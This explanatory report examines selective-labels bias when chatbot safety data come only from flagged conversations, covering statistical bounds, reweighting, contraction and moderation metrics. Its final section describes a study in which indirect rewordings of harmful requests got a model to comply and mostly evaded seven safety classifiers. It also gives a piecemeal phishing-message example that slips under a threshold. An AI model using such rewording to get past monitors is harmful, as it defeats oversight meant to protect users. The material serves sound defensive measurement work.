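# Selective-labels bias in safety training data drawn from flagged conversations

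## How flagged conversations become training data, and why the rest stay unlabelled

Companies that run AI chatbots train them to handle dangerous requests safely, partly using the chatbots' own conversations with users. Nobody can read all of these conversations, so developers rely on flaggers, meaning anything that marks a conversation for safety review: a classifier (a program that scores text for some kind of harm), a user report, or a human reviewer. People label the flagged conversations as harmful or harmless, and developers use those labels in the next round of training. The unflagged conversations, usually the overwhelming majority, get no label.

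A dataset has selective labels when an earlier decision determines which cases get labelled. Treating the labelled cases as representative of the rest leads to bias. Flagged-only data, which contains only conversations that a flagger selected, over-represents the harms flaggers already recognise and omits the ones they miss.

### One conversation through the pipeline

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a text message that impersonates a bank to trick the recipient into giving up a password, and the chatbot writes it. A classifier scores the conversation above the threshold its operators set, so it is sent to a review queue. A reviewer checks it against the company's usage policy and labels it as fraud. A writer, or a second language model following written instructions, then composes the response the chatbot should have given, perhaps a refusal with some advice on spotting such messages. The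 user's request and the new response make a training pair. Engineers train the chatbot on thousands of these pairs until it imitates the better responses, a procedure known as supervised fine-tuning.

Engineers also add the reviewer's label to the data they use to retrain the classifier. If the reviewer had decided that the request was harmless, for example because it came from a bank's security team preparing a staff exercise, engineers would have added that label too, and the retrained classifier would score similar requests slightly lower.

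A second user gets the same fraudulent message in pieces, by asking for a friendly reminder about account security, then a more urgent version, then a good place to put a link. The conversation scores just under the threshold. No reviewer opens it and no writer corrects the response, so neither the chatbot nor the classifier trains on it as an example of harm. It stays in the logs without a label. Nobody has judged it harmless, but an engineer who takes "unlabelled" to mean "safe" may use it as an example of good behaviour.

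Real services run several flaggers at once. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that monitor conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in real time. Each classifier is a prompted or fine-tuned Claude model designed to detect a particular kind of violation. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and takes reports from users.

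### What the counts measure

The running example is an invented chatbot service with 1,000,000 conversations a week. Its flaggers mark 10,000 of them, and reviewers confirm 6,000 of those as harmful. A conversation counts as harmful if a careful reviewer applying the policy would label it a violation or a safety failure, even if no reviewer has opened it.

Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. The team can compute it from its own review queue. Two other measures depend on M, the unknown number of harmful conversations among the 990,000 that no flagger marked.

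- Recall, the share of all harmful conversations that the flaggers mark, is 6,000 / (6,000 + M).
- Prevalence, the share of all conversations that are harmful, flagged or not, is (6,000 + M) / 1,000,000.

If M is 2,000, recall is 75% and prevalence is 0.8%. If M is 14,000, recall is 30% and prevalence is 2%. The review queue looks the same in both cases, with 10,000 flags, 6,000 of them confirmed, and a precision of 60%. Assuming the reviewers are right, the flagged data establish that prevalence is at least 0.6% but give no useful upper bound.

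The figure of 6,000 also mixes two kinds of conversation. In some, the user asked for something forbidden and the chatbot declined, so a confirmed harm doesn't always mean that the chatbot misbehaved. In others the chatbot complied. These are model failures, meaning conversations in which the model's own response was unsafe. A classifier that reads only the user's messages can't tell the two kinds apart, and it has little to go on when the chatbot answers an innocent question about medicine with a dangerously wrong dose. The two kinds also need different handling, because a good refusal can go into the training set unchanged, while somebody has to rewrite a failure.

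### The bail problem

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave the standard statement of selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which examines whether machines predict better than human decision-makers, using judges' bail decisions as an example. When a judge releases a defendant until trial, the court eventually learns whether that person came back for the hearing, but nobody learns whether a defendant who was refused release would have come back. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a prediction program's score on them may not hold for the rest.

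Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a further difficulty, which they call unobservables. A judge may react to something in the courtroom that isn't recorded in the file, and it may also be related to whether the defendant returns. Defendants with identical files can then differ systematically according to whether they impressed the judge.

*Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) describes the set-up with two variables, the decision D and the outcome Y. Y is either 0 or 1 when D = 1 (the judge grants bail), and is missing when D = 0. A missing value is different from a zero, but the engineer above treated the unlabelled fraud as zeros.

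The parts carry over to chatbots as follows.

| | Bail | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A defendant | A conversation |
| Who or what decides | The judge | The flagger |
| Decision that reveals the label (D = 1) | Release | A flag, followed by review |
| Label (Y) | Whether the defendant returns to court | Whether the conversation is harmful |
| Cases with no label (D = 0) | Detained defendants | Unflagged conversations |
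| Knowledge outside the record | What the judge noticed in court | What a user who files a report knows about the consequences |

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) includes social media content moderation in its survey of fields where selective labels occur, alongside medical testing, hiring and credit.

Bail records lack outcomes for the defendants who looked most dangerous, because judges release the people who look safe. Safety data have the opposite gap. Flaggers pick out the conversations that look dangerous, so the ones that looked fine go unlabelled. Unfamiliar or disguised harms will tend to be among those unlabelled conversations.

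Training only on flagged conversations changes what a model estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that, for human decisions in general, a model trained only on the observed outcomes estimates how likely an event is among people for whom a human already predicted it. In the chatbot service, a classifier retrained on the 10,000 reviewed conversations estimates how likely a conversation is to be harmful given that the current flaggers found it suspicious, but its operators will apply it to all 1,000,000. Evaluation has the same problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) argues that the main difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system one hopes to improve, as they do when a team tests a new classifier on conversations the old one selected.

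Chatbot developers are much better off than courts in one respect, though, because they can still get the missing labels. An unflagged conversation has already taken place and left a transcript that a reviewer could read and label. A detained defendant's label doesn't exist. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that there are methods for filling in such labels, but that all of them depend on assumptions nobody can verify. Much of the statistical work on handling selective labels exists because courts can't obtain the missing labels directly.

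The exceptions to this advantage are cases where a flag changes the conversation itself. According to the consultancy Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 can block queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and send them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. A reviewer can still judge the user's request in a rerouted session, but nobody sees what Fable 5 would have answered, so the label for model failures is lost, just as it is for the detained defendant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder change. OpenAI trained the model so that its refusals can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. The chatbot in those users' conversations is then more cautious than the one everyone else gets.

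### Why developers rely on flags

The unflagged conversations stay unlabelled mostly because reviewing them would take too much time. In the example service, a reviewer reads, on average, fewer than two flagged conversations to find a harmful one. A reviewer drawing at random from the 990,000 unflagged conversations would have to read about 70 if M is 14,000 and about 500 if M is 2,000. At two minutes a conversation (a guess, and a low one for long chats), reviewing the flagged queue takes about 330 hours a week, or eight or nine full-time people. Reviewing everything else would take 33,000 hours a week, or more than 800 people.

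An LLM judge is a language model prompted to label conversations, either in place of human reviewers or before they see them. It makes reading conversations far cheaper but doesn't remove the selection. If people review only the conversations the judge picks out, the judge is another flagger, and it too will miss some that should be flagged.

Protecting reviewers from distressing material costs money. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists precautions for people who label sensitive material, including mandated breaks, blurred or greyscale images, the right to opt out of unpleasant tasks and, for some workers, regular wellbeing surveys. Flagged conversations need these precautions far more than random ones, most of which are dull. But the money comes from the same budget, so a team that has paid for the precautions has less left to review unflagged conversations.

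Privacy rules can also favour flagged conversations outright. Anthropic's consumer privacy policy lets users opt out of having their chats train its models. Despite an opt-out, Anthropic "will use Inputs and Outputs for model improvement" if the conversation has been flagged for safety or the user has reported it to the company. This wording, in force from July 8, 2026, is quoted by ConductAtlas, which compares successive versions of the policy. Anthropic says it uses the flagged conversations to better detect harmful content, enforce its policies and do safety research. The preceding version, from January 2026, has almost the same exception. In *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a plain-language list of changes, Anthropic tells readers of the July version that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, but doesn't mention the exception.

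Conversations from a user who has opted out enter training only through safety flags or the user's own reports. Under this rule, all of Anthropic's training data from that user is flagged-only.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on anyone's conversations unless a safety flag, a user report or an explicit opt-in applied, so flagged material was nearly all the production data the company could train on. In August 2025 Anthropic reversed the default, and conversations may now train models unless the user turns the setting off. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic therefore has unflagged conversations it may train on, though the users who left the setting on may not resemble those who turned it off. For a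 developer under terms like these, privacy is a weaker reason for using only flagged data than it was, and cost must explain more of the practice.

Retention periods, like consent rules, make flagged conversations more available for labelling than the rest. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not. The changes didn't cover business customers or developers who reach Claude through its programming interface. Dataconomy, a technology news site, reported that before the change Anthropic deleted ordinary chats within 30 days but could keep flagged ones for up to two years. An unflagged transcript from a user who opted out is therefore available to a reviewer for about a month. After that its label can't be recovered, as in the bail case.

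These clauses all concern training and storage. They don't determine whether a company may have someone read unflagged conversations only to count the harms in them.

### What the laboratories disclose

The pipeline described above is a composite, and laboratories confirm parts of it in varying detail. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 is unusually specific, though now old. The main dataset for steering the model's refusals came from production traffic, with users' consent. OpenAI used its moderation classifier, GPT-4 and human reviewers to sort the prompts into content categories. A GPT-4 classifier then graded the new model's responses against a written rubric, and training rewarded the model for refusing prompts that OpenAI knew to be harmful and for answering prompts it knew to be safe. This graded reward largely replaced the hand-written refusals used in the simple version of the pipeline.

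Besides production traffic, OpenAI used prompts from red-teamers (people paid to attack the model), synthetic prompts and other datasets. It also had models rewrite forbidden requests into near-identical harmless ones to teach GPT-4 where the boundary lay. The finished model responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That reduction is the combined result of all these measures, so it can't show what the production data contributed.

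Newer documents give less detail. The data and training section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card refers to "diverse datasets" and a filtering process, and explains in general terms that reinforcement learning helps the model follow safety policies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, confirms that OpenAI may train the model on interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs, but does not mention flagged conversations. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes training on "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors", which could come from flagged traffic, invented prompts or both.

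Anthropic's privacy documents are more direct, but they don't settle whether flagged conversations train the Claude that the public talks to. The earlier policy said that flagged content, once separated from the user's identity, trained both safety classifiers and "internal generative models", and an older Anthropic notice on model training lists flagged conversations among its sources of training data. A later help page, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, describes a narrower purpose of improving detection and enforcement, including by training models for the company's Safeguards team. That wording clearly covers the classifiers but leaves open whether it covers the public Claude, and the July 2026 phrase "model improvement" could be read either way.

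The most informative recent disclosure concerns testing. OpenAI reports Astra's results on what it calls Production Benchmarks, conversations representative of difficult examples from real traffic and built around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The warning applies equally to any training set assembled the same way, because a developer can only collect failures that someone or something has already noticed.

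## What flagged conversations can and cannot tell you

The example service can calculate its precision from its 10,000 flags and 6,000 confirmed harms, but these counts barely constrain the total number of harmful conversations. M, the number of harmful conversations among the 990,000 unflagged ones, could be anywhere from zero to 990,000. Recall would be 100% if M were zero. If M were 990,000, the total would be 996,000 and recall would be 0.6%.

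### The bounds in general

Let N be the number of conversations, F the number that flaggers mark, and H the number of those that reviewers confirm as harmful. Assuming the reviewers are right:

- Precision is H / F.
- Total harm lies between H and H + (N − F).
- Prevalence lies between H / N and (H + N − F) / N.
- Recall lies between H / (H + N − F) and 1.

The distance between the two prevalence bounds is (N − F) / N, which is the share of traffic that nobody labelled. In the example, that is 99 percentage points. If the team doubled its flags to 20,000 and reviewed every one, the distance would shrink to 98 points.

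The flagged data alone cannot rule out the implausible possibility that 99.6% of the conversations are harmful. A team that rules it out using an outside assumption should work out how strong that assumption has to be. Suppose a flagged conversation is at least k times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. Then at most 60% / k of the unflagged conversations are harmful, and the bounds tighten as follows.

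| Assumed k | Most harmful conversations the flaggers could have missed | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 594,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 59,400 | 9% |
| 100 | 5,940 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 594 | 91% |

Setting k = 1 means assuming that flaggers find harm at least as well as random selection would. To claim that they catch half of all harm, the team has to assume that a flagged conversation is about a hundred times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one. That may be true, but the review queue contains no evidence either way, because k depends on the harm rate among conversations nobody has read. Labelling a random sample of those conversations is the direct way to narrow the bounds.

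Some comparisons work without knowing M. Suppose two classifiers run on the same week's traffic, reviewers read everything either one flags, and classifier A finds 4,500 harmful conversations while classifier B finds 3,000. Both recalls have the same unknown denominator, so A's recall is 1.5 times B's whatever M is. The team can also calculate the effect of a higher threshold. If the stricter setting would have produced 5,000 flags, 4,000 of them harmful, precision would rise to 80% and the service would miss a third of the harmful conversations it now finds. Neither calculation works across different weeks, when the total may have changed, or for a new classifier whose flags nobody has reviewed.

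### Facebook's 97 percent

For several years, Facebook published a proactive rate for hate speech, which is the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. Kantor, in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, put the rate at 23.6% for late 2017 and about 95% in 2020, and by the autumn of 2021 it had passed 97%. Meta's *Proactive rate* calls the measure "an indicator of how effectively we detect violations", but the rate counts only content that Facebook acted on, so it leaves out hate speech that neither the software nor any user caught.

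Internal documents that became public in 2021 gave a very different picture. According to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an interview with former employee Frances Haugen, quotes a 2021 study as saying "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate". These are all estimates, and they don't all use the same unit. The Journal's percentages refer to views, but it also reported that employees thought the company removed a "low-single-digit percent" of offending posts. A few widely shared posts could make the two measures differ.

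The public and internal figures are compatible. Suppose there are 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 4,000, of which it found 3,880 itself. The proactive rate is 97% and recall is 4%. If the company then makes reporting harder and removals prompted by users fall from 120 to 40, the proactive rate rises to 99% while 80 more hateful posts stay up. Something like this seems to have happened at Facebook. The documents described in Fox Business show that it cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its technology look more successful than it was.

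Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied publicly in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Rosen conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that the company should be judged by prevalence. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 in every 10,000 views. Rosen added that counting removals leaves out content that Facebook shows to fewer people because it isn't confident enough to delete it.

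Rosen was right about the proactive rate, and prevalence is better in that it comes from a sample of everything people viewed. But it doesn't answer the employees' question. A prevalence of 0.05% means that users rarely saw hate speech. That could be true even while automated removal caught only 4% of it, if hate speech was rare to begin with or if demotion kept most of it out of sight. Facebook's measure is also narrower than the example service's prevalence, which includes harms the flaggers caught. Meta's *Prevalence* describes Facebook's measure as the views of violating content that the company failed to prevent, which is closer to M / N.

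Meta still doesn't list recall among its measures. Its *Hateful Conduct* page lists prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored content. In 2025 the company added precision, which Meta's *Precision* says it estimates from samples of content it has acted on. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. An outsider can't work out recall from these measures, because prevalence counts views and the removal figures count pieces of content. Meta could report recall, though. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) treats recall as an ordinary estimation problem and proposes stratified sampling, which draws more heavily from some groups of content than others, to reduce the labelling needed. Its case study of Reddit found that the EU law's wording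 allows several different recall figures.

Removal counts are just as hard to interpret on their own. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Meta had just rewritten its hate-speech rules. It had also begun to rely more on user reports for less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The count could have fallen because Meta searched less, because it banned less, or because people posted less hateful content.

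Even measured prevalence can change when the labelling changes. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06%–0.07% to 0.09%–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how reviewers were trained and worked. The same document announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. In the next report, the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10%–0.11% to 0.07%–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be the whole explanation, but if similar models both remove content and measure what remains, the published figure will leave out violations they overlook in both tasks.

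A chatbot developer would also have difficulty copying the method because Meta's samples exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, and almost all chatbot conversations are private.

### Why reweighting cannot fill the gap

A team that has only flagged data may hope to correct it statistically. The standard method is to count under-represented cases more than once. If a conversation had a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample, it counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar conversations that were left out. This multiplier, one divided by the chance of selection, is called the inverse-probability weight.

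The correction does nothing when a classifier flags every conversation that scores above a fixed threshold. Those conversations had a selection chance of 1, so each gets a weight of 1. Conversations below the threshold had a chance of 0, so their weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined, and they have no labels to weight anyway. If all the flags in the example came from such a classifier, the weighted total would be 6,000 harmful conversations, the same count the team started with.

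*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* identifies the missing condition as positivity, also called overlap. Every case must have some chance of getting a label, whatever its recorded features X, so P(D = 1 | X) > 0. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail. A program trained on released defendants will still produce a risk score for a murder suspect, but only by extrapolating from people arrested for other offenses.

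Engineers can remove the zeros by leaving the classifier's score out of X and estimating the chance of a flag from the topic alone. Say 1,000 conversations last week were about messages from banks, the classifier flagged 100 of them, and reviewers confirmed that 80 were harmful. The flag rate is 10%, so each flagged conversation gets a weight of 10, and the estimate is 800 harmful conversations out of 1,000. But the classifier flagged those 100 because it rated them most likely to be harmful. Most of the other 900 may come from people asking whether a text they received was genuine, in which case 800 is far too high.

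Weighting therefore needs a second condition, which is that among cases with the same recorded features, whether a case got a label must not depend on what the label would be (Y ⊥ D | X). This condition fails when something outside the record, like the judge's impression of a defendant in court, influenced both the selection and the outcome.

User reports are the clearest case of conversations being flagged for reasons the logs don't record. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 50 of 1,000 conversations about medicine doses, and all 1,000 look alike in every feature the engineers log. Some users check the answer with a pharmacist, so users report 30 of the 50 wrong answers but only 20 of the 950 right ones. Reviewers then see 50 reports, 60% of them about wrong answers. Because users report 5% of the conversations overall, each report gets a weight of 20, and the weighted estimate is 600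 wrong answers, twelve times the true number.

| How a conversation gets its label | Are the reasons on record? | Did every conversation have a chance? | Can weights correct the sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a fixed threshold | Yes, if the team logs scores and versions | No | No |
| User report | Mostly not | Unlikely, since some users never report | No |
| Reviewer browsing the logs | Only if the reviewer notes them | Unclear | Rarely |
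| Random draw at a known rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Medical researchers face selection that depends on unrecorded factors. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of neurological prognosis, argues that the assumptions behind these corrections are hard to justify when the prognosis itself affects which outcomes doctors see, and unmeasured bedside factors may also affect this. A chatbot team that flags conversations with a classifier is better placed because it can log everything that determined the score. It still has no labels below the threshold, so it has to read some of those conversations. Once it samples them with known probabilities, weights become useful for training too.

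### Contraction, or learning from decision-makers who disagree

Some decision-makers reveal more labels than others, and researchers can learn from the difference. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a method that uses this difference to test whether a prediction program would do better than human judges. The following example uses invented numbers.

1. A court assigns defendants to judges at random, so that every judge gets a similar mix. The most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a stricter judge releases 700 of 1,000.
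2. The program ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk.
3. The researchers strike out the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700, the same number as the stricter judge released.
4. They count how many of those 700 failed to return to court. The court knows the answer for each of them, because the lenient judge released them all.
5. They compare that count with the failures among the stricter judge's 700.

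If 40 of the program's 700 defendants failed to return to court, compared with 56 of the stricter judge's 700, the program did better at the same release rate. The researchers never had to guess a missing outcome, and random assignment keeps whatever the judges noticed in court from biasing the comparison.

The method has limits even in court. It can't evaluate the program at a release rate above the most lenient judge's 90%. It also assumes the program would have detained the same 100 people that judge detained, so the estimate gets worse the more their decisions differ. And it depends on the lenient judge having heard enough cases.

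In a safety pipeline, the lenient judge corresponds to the flagger with the lowest threshold, which reveals the most labels. Operators set the thresholds, so they can meet both assumptions by design. Suppose they apply a lower threshold to a random half of the week's traffic, and it flags 10,000 of 500,000 conversations, of which 4,000 are harmful. In the other half, the current threshold flags 5,000 conversations, of which 3,000 are harmful. A new classifier then ranks the first group's 10,000 flagged conversations, and 3,400 of its top 5,000 are harmful. For the same amount of reviewing, the new classifier combined with the lower threshold finds 400 more harmful conversations than the current threshold does.

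But with classifiers, the random split is hardly necessary. Contraction needs random assignment because the strict judge can't go back and decide the lenient judge's cases. Engineers can run a second classifier on stored transcripts, so they could lower the threshold on one batch of traffic, have reviewers label the conversations it flags, and compute from that batch alone what the current threshold and the new classifier would each have caught. With or without a random split, they learn nothing about conversations below the lower threshold, so M gets smaller but is still unknown.

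Contraction suits human reviewers better, in a queue where front-line staff decide which flagged conversations go to a specialist for the final label, because some staff will pass on more than others. Assignment is close to random if the queue gives the next conversation to the next free reviewer, but not if it routes by language or severity. Shifts can also make assignment less random. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that child-abuse hotline workers on nights and weekends may take very different calls from their colleagues. Contraction doesn't work for user reports, because nobody assigns users to conversations.

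*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the idea a firmer basis. It treats the assignment of a decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection to the outcome. The decision-makers must differ systematically in how they decide cases with the same recorded features, and their assignment must be independent of the unrecorded features. The assignment must also not affect the outcome directly, a condition that chatbot teams could easily break. If a lower threshold also makes the chatbot block or soften its answers, the two halves of the traffic no longer contain the same kind of conversation. For teams with a suitable set-up, D'Amour points to recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improves on current heuristics and gives statistically efficient estimates.

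### Expert consistency, or learning from decision-makers who agree

Neither contraction nor reweighting works where every decision-maker makes the same choice. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a method for these cases. If experts always decide a certain kind of case the same way, the method assumes they are right and uses their decision as the label.

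1. Train a model to predict the experts' decision D from the case file. Every case has a decision, so no labels are missing at this stage.
2. Pick out the cases where the predicted chance of a label-revealing decision, P(D = 1 | X), is below a small cutoff. The experiments used 0.05.
3. Give those cases the label that the experts' decision implies.
4. Add them to the cases with observed outcomes and train on both, using inverse-probability weights to correct the selection that remains.

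The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, from 2010 to 2014. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate. The outcome, whether the child was living away from home within 730 days, is recorded only for the referrals they investigated. On the real data, the method barely changed overall performance, probably because call workers' decisions to dismiss a referral could seldom be predicted with much confidence.

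The researchers also built a partly artificial version of the data in which the confident dismissals were correct. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed cases in this data, but testing it on labelled cases alone did not reveal the fault. That should worry anyone who tests a safety classifier on flagged conversations. The method repaired the fault, but this is weaker evidence because the artificial labels satisfied the method's main assumption by construction.

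Agreement between experts is hard to measure because usually only one expert sees each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction, and trust a confident prediction only if it rests on the decisions of several experts. On hotline data, this improved precision for high-risk cases that the recorded outcome had missed. They warn that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or bias, and that you can't tell from the observed data alone whether they do.

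A classifier with a fixed threshold is perfectly consistent, so the predicted chance of a flag is zero for every conversation below the threshold. If the example service ran only such a classifier, the method would label all 990,000 unflagged conversations harmless. M would be zero and recall 100% by assumption, which is the same mistake as treating "unlabelled" as "safe". Agreement between several classifiers adds a little evidence, but less if they share a base model, since they are then likely to miss the same things.

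Front-line reviewers are closer to the kind of experts the method relies on. If dozens of them reliably dismiss flagged conversations in which novelists ask about a fictional poisoning, engineers can reasonably label those conversations harmless without sending each one to a specialist. The reviewers have at least read the flagged conversations, whereas engineers have no expert decisions to learn from for the unflagged ones.

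### When the flag blocks the answer

When a classifier blocks a request before the model replies, or a safeguard reroutes it, reviewers can't label whether the model would have failed. Usually the unflagged conversations are the ones missing labels, but here the gap is reversed, because someone could still read and label the answers in those conversations, while the blocked ones contain no answer.

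The same method gives bounds for blocked conversations. Suppose the example service blocked 3,000 of its 10,000 flagged conversations, and reviewers found 2,000 model failures among the 7,000 that the chatbot answered. Without the block, the flagged conversations would have produced between 2,000 and 5,000 failures. The true number matters even though no user saw the blocked answers. If the model would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway, the block mostly costs money and annoys people. If it would have complied, the classifier is the only safeguard, and anyone who gets past it will get an answer.

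A developer can fill this gap by running the prompt offline. Engineers copy the conversation up to the blocked message and load it into a closed test environment with the same model version, instructions and tools, but with the block switched off. A reviewer then labels the model's answer. When a safeguard passes the request to a different model, as Anthropic's does with some Claude Fable 5 queries, engineers can follow the same procedure with the model that would otherwise have replied.

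Each prompt needs to be run several times, because a model can respond differently each time. If 3 of 10 answers to a request are unsafe, its failure rate is about 30%, and averaging these rates over a random sample of blocked requests gives an estimate for all of them. Rare failures need many more runs, because a request that gets an unsafe answer 1% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting ten safe ones in a row.

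An offline run shows only the next reply. The user might then have rephrased the request or pressed on, and a second model playing the user can only approximate what they would have done. Live web pages may also have changed since the conversation, and the company may have retired the model version. If a model is more cautious with users whom the company has marked as high-risk, as OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be, the test has to include that mark. The answers also need secure storage, since a successful run on a blocked biology question may produce exactly the text the block was meant to prevent.

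The neurological study *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* keeps the standard measures for cases whose outcome is certain and uses experts' guesses about the unseen outcome for the rest. A chatbot team could do the same with requests it can no longer replay, provided it reports the guesses separately from the failures that reviewers saw.

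## Working out which harms each flagger misses

A team can predict which kinds of harm M contains, even though flagged data can't show how large M is. Each flagger responds to particular signals and will usually miss a harm that doesn't produce them.

1. List everything that can send a conversation to review, including routes that other teams run, such as complaints to customer support.
2. Write down what makes each one fire. For a classifier, this means which text it reads, what examples engineers trained it on and where they set the threshold. For a user report, it means what the user has to notice, object to and do.
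3. Name harms that would not produce that signal.
4. Compare the lists. A harm that appears on all of them will reach a reviewer only by luck.

For the example service, a first attempt might look like this.

| Flagger | What makes it fire | Harms unlikely to trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the user's messages | Wording that resembles known harms | Indirectly worded requests, innocent questions with dangerous answers, languages with little training data |
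| User report | A user who notices a problem, objects to it and bothers to report it | Harmful help the user wanted, flattery, errors the user never discovers |
| Reviewer | A conversation that reaches the queue and fits a policy category | Whatever the other flaggers miss, harms the policy doesn't name |

The fraudulent bank message that a user obtained in pieces is on all three lists. The classifier missed it, and the user had no reason to report it because they got what they wanted.

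The third column is guesswork until someone tests it. An engineer can easily test a classifier by writing a few dozen examples of a suspected miss and counting how many it flags. Nobody will think of every miss in advance, but clustering the unflagged conversations can reveal a few of the others.

### Classifiers and indirect wording

Developers usually judge a safety classifier by its recall on a benchmark of harmful requests, where every catch counts the same. But catching a request adds nothing if the chatbot would have refused it anyway, so *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures recall separately on the requests a chatbot answers and those it refuses.

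A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it with nothing softened. All three are meant to make the same request. Two people checked 100 of the sets. One judged that the request stayed the same in 97 of them, and the other judged that it did in all 100.

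Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight responses gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and for 297 of those, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

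Seven safety classifiers then scored the same requests. Four used the text of the request, and the other three (two probes and a method called Latent Guard) used the chatbot's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts (a 1% false positive rate) from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The first three columns of figures below are for the indirect versions.

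| Classifier | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |

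Every classifier caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The gap also appeared at the other two levels. gpt-oss-safeguard caught the two kinds of request at nearly equal rates in the table, but its ratio was 2.0 on the direct versions. AUROC, a common summary statistic, doesn't show this gap. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, and on the indirect requests it was .83 or better for six of the seven classifiers. Looser thresholds narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the four text classifiers flagged about 10% of harmless prompts, they still caught refused requests 1.7 times as often as answered ones on average.

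Flagged data therefore over-represents requests the chatbot already handles well. The chatbot answered 53% of the indirect requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged roughly 80 that it refused and 14 that it answered, so only about 15% of a training set built from those flags would be requests the chatbot got wrong. Most of the labelling effort would go to refusals that needed no correction. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the share would be about 49%, close to the actual 53%, so the distortion depends heavily on which classifier a team uses.

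Pooled over the four text classifiers, recall was higher on refused requests than on answered ones in all eight of Karne's harm categories, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.88. Karne split the requests by category to check whether the classifiers were right to flag answered requests less often because those requests were milder.

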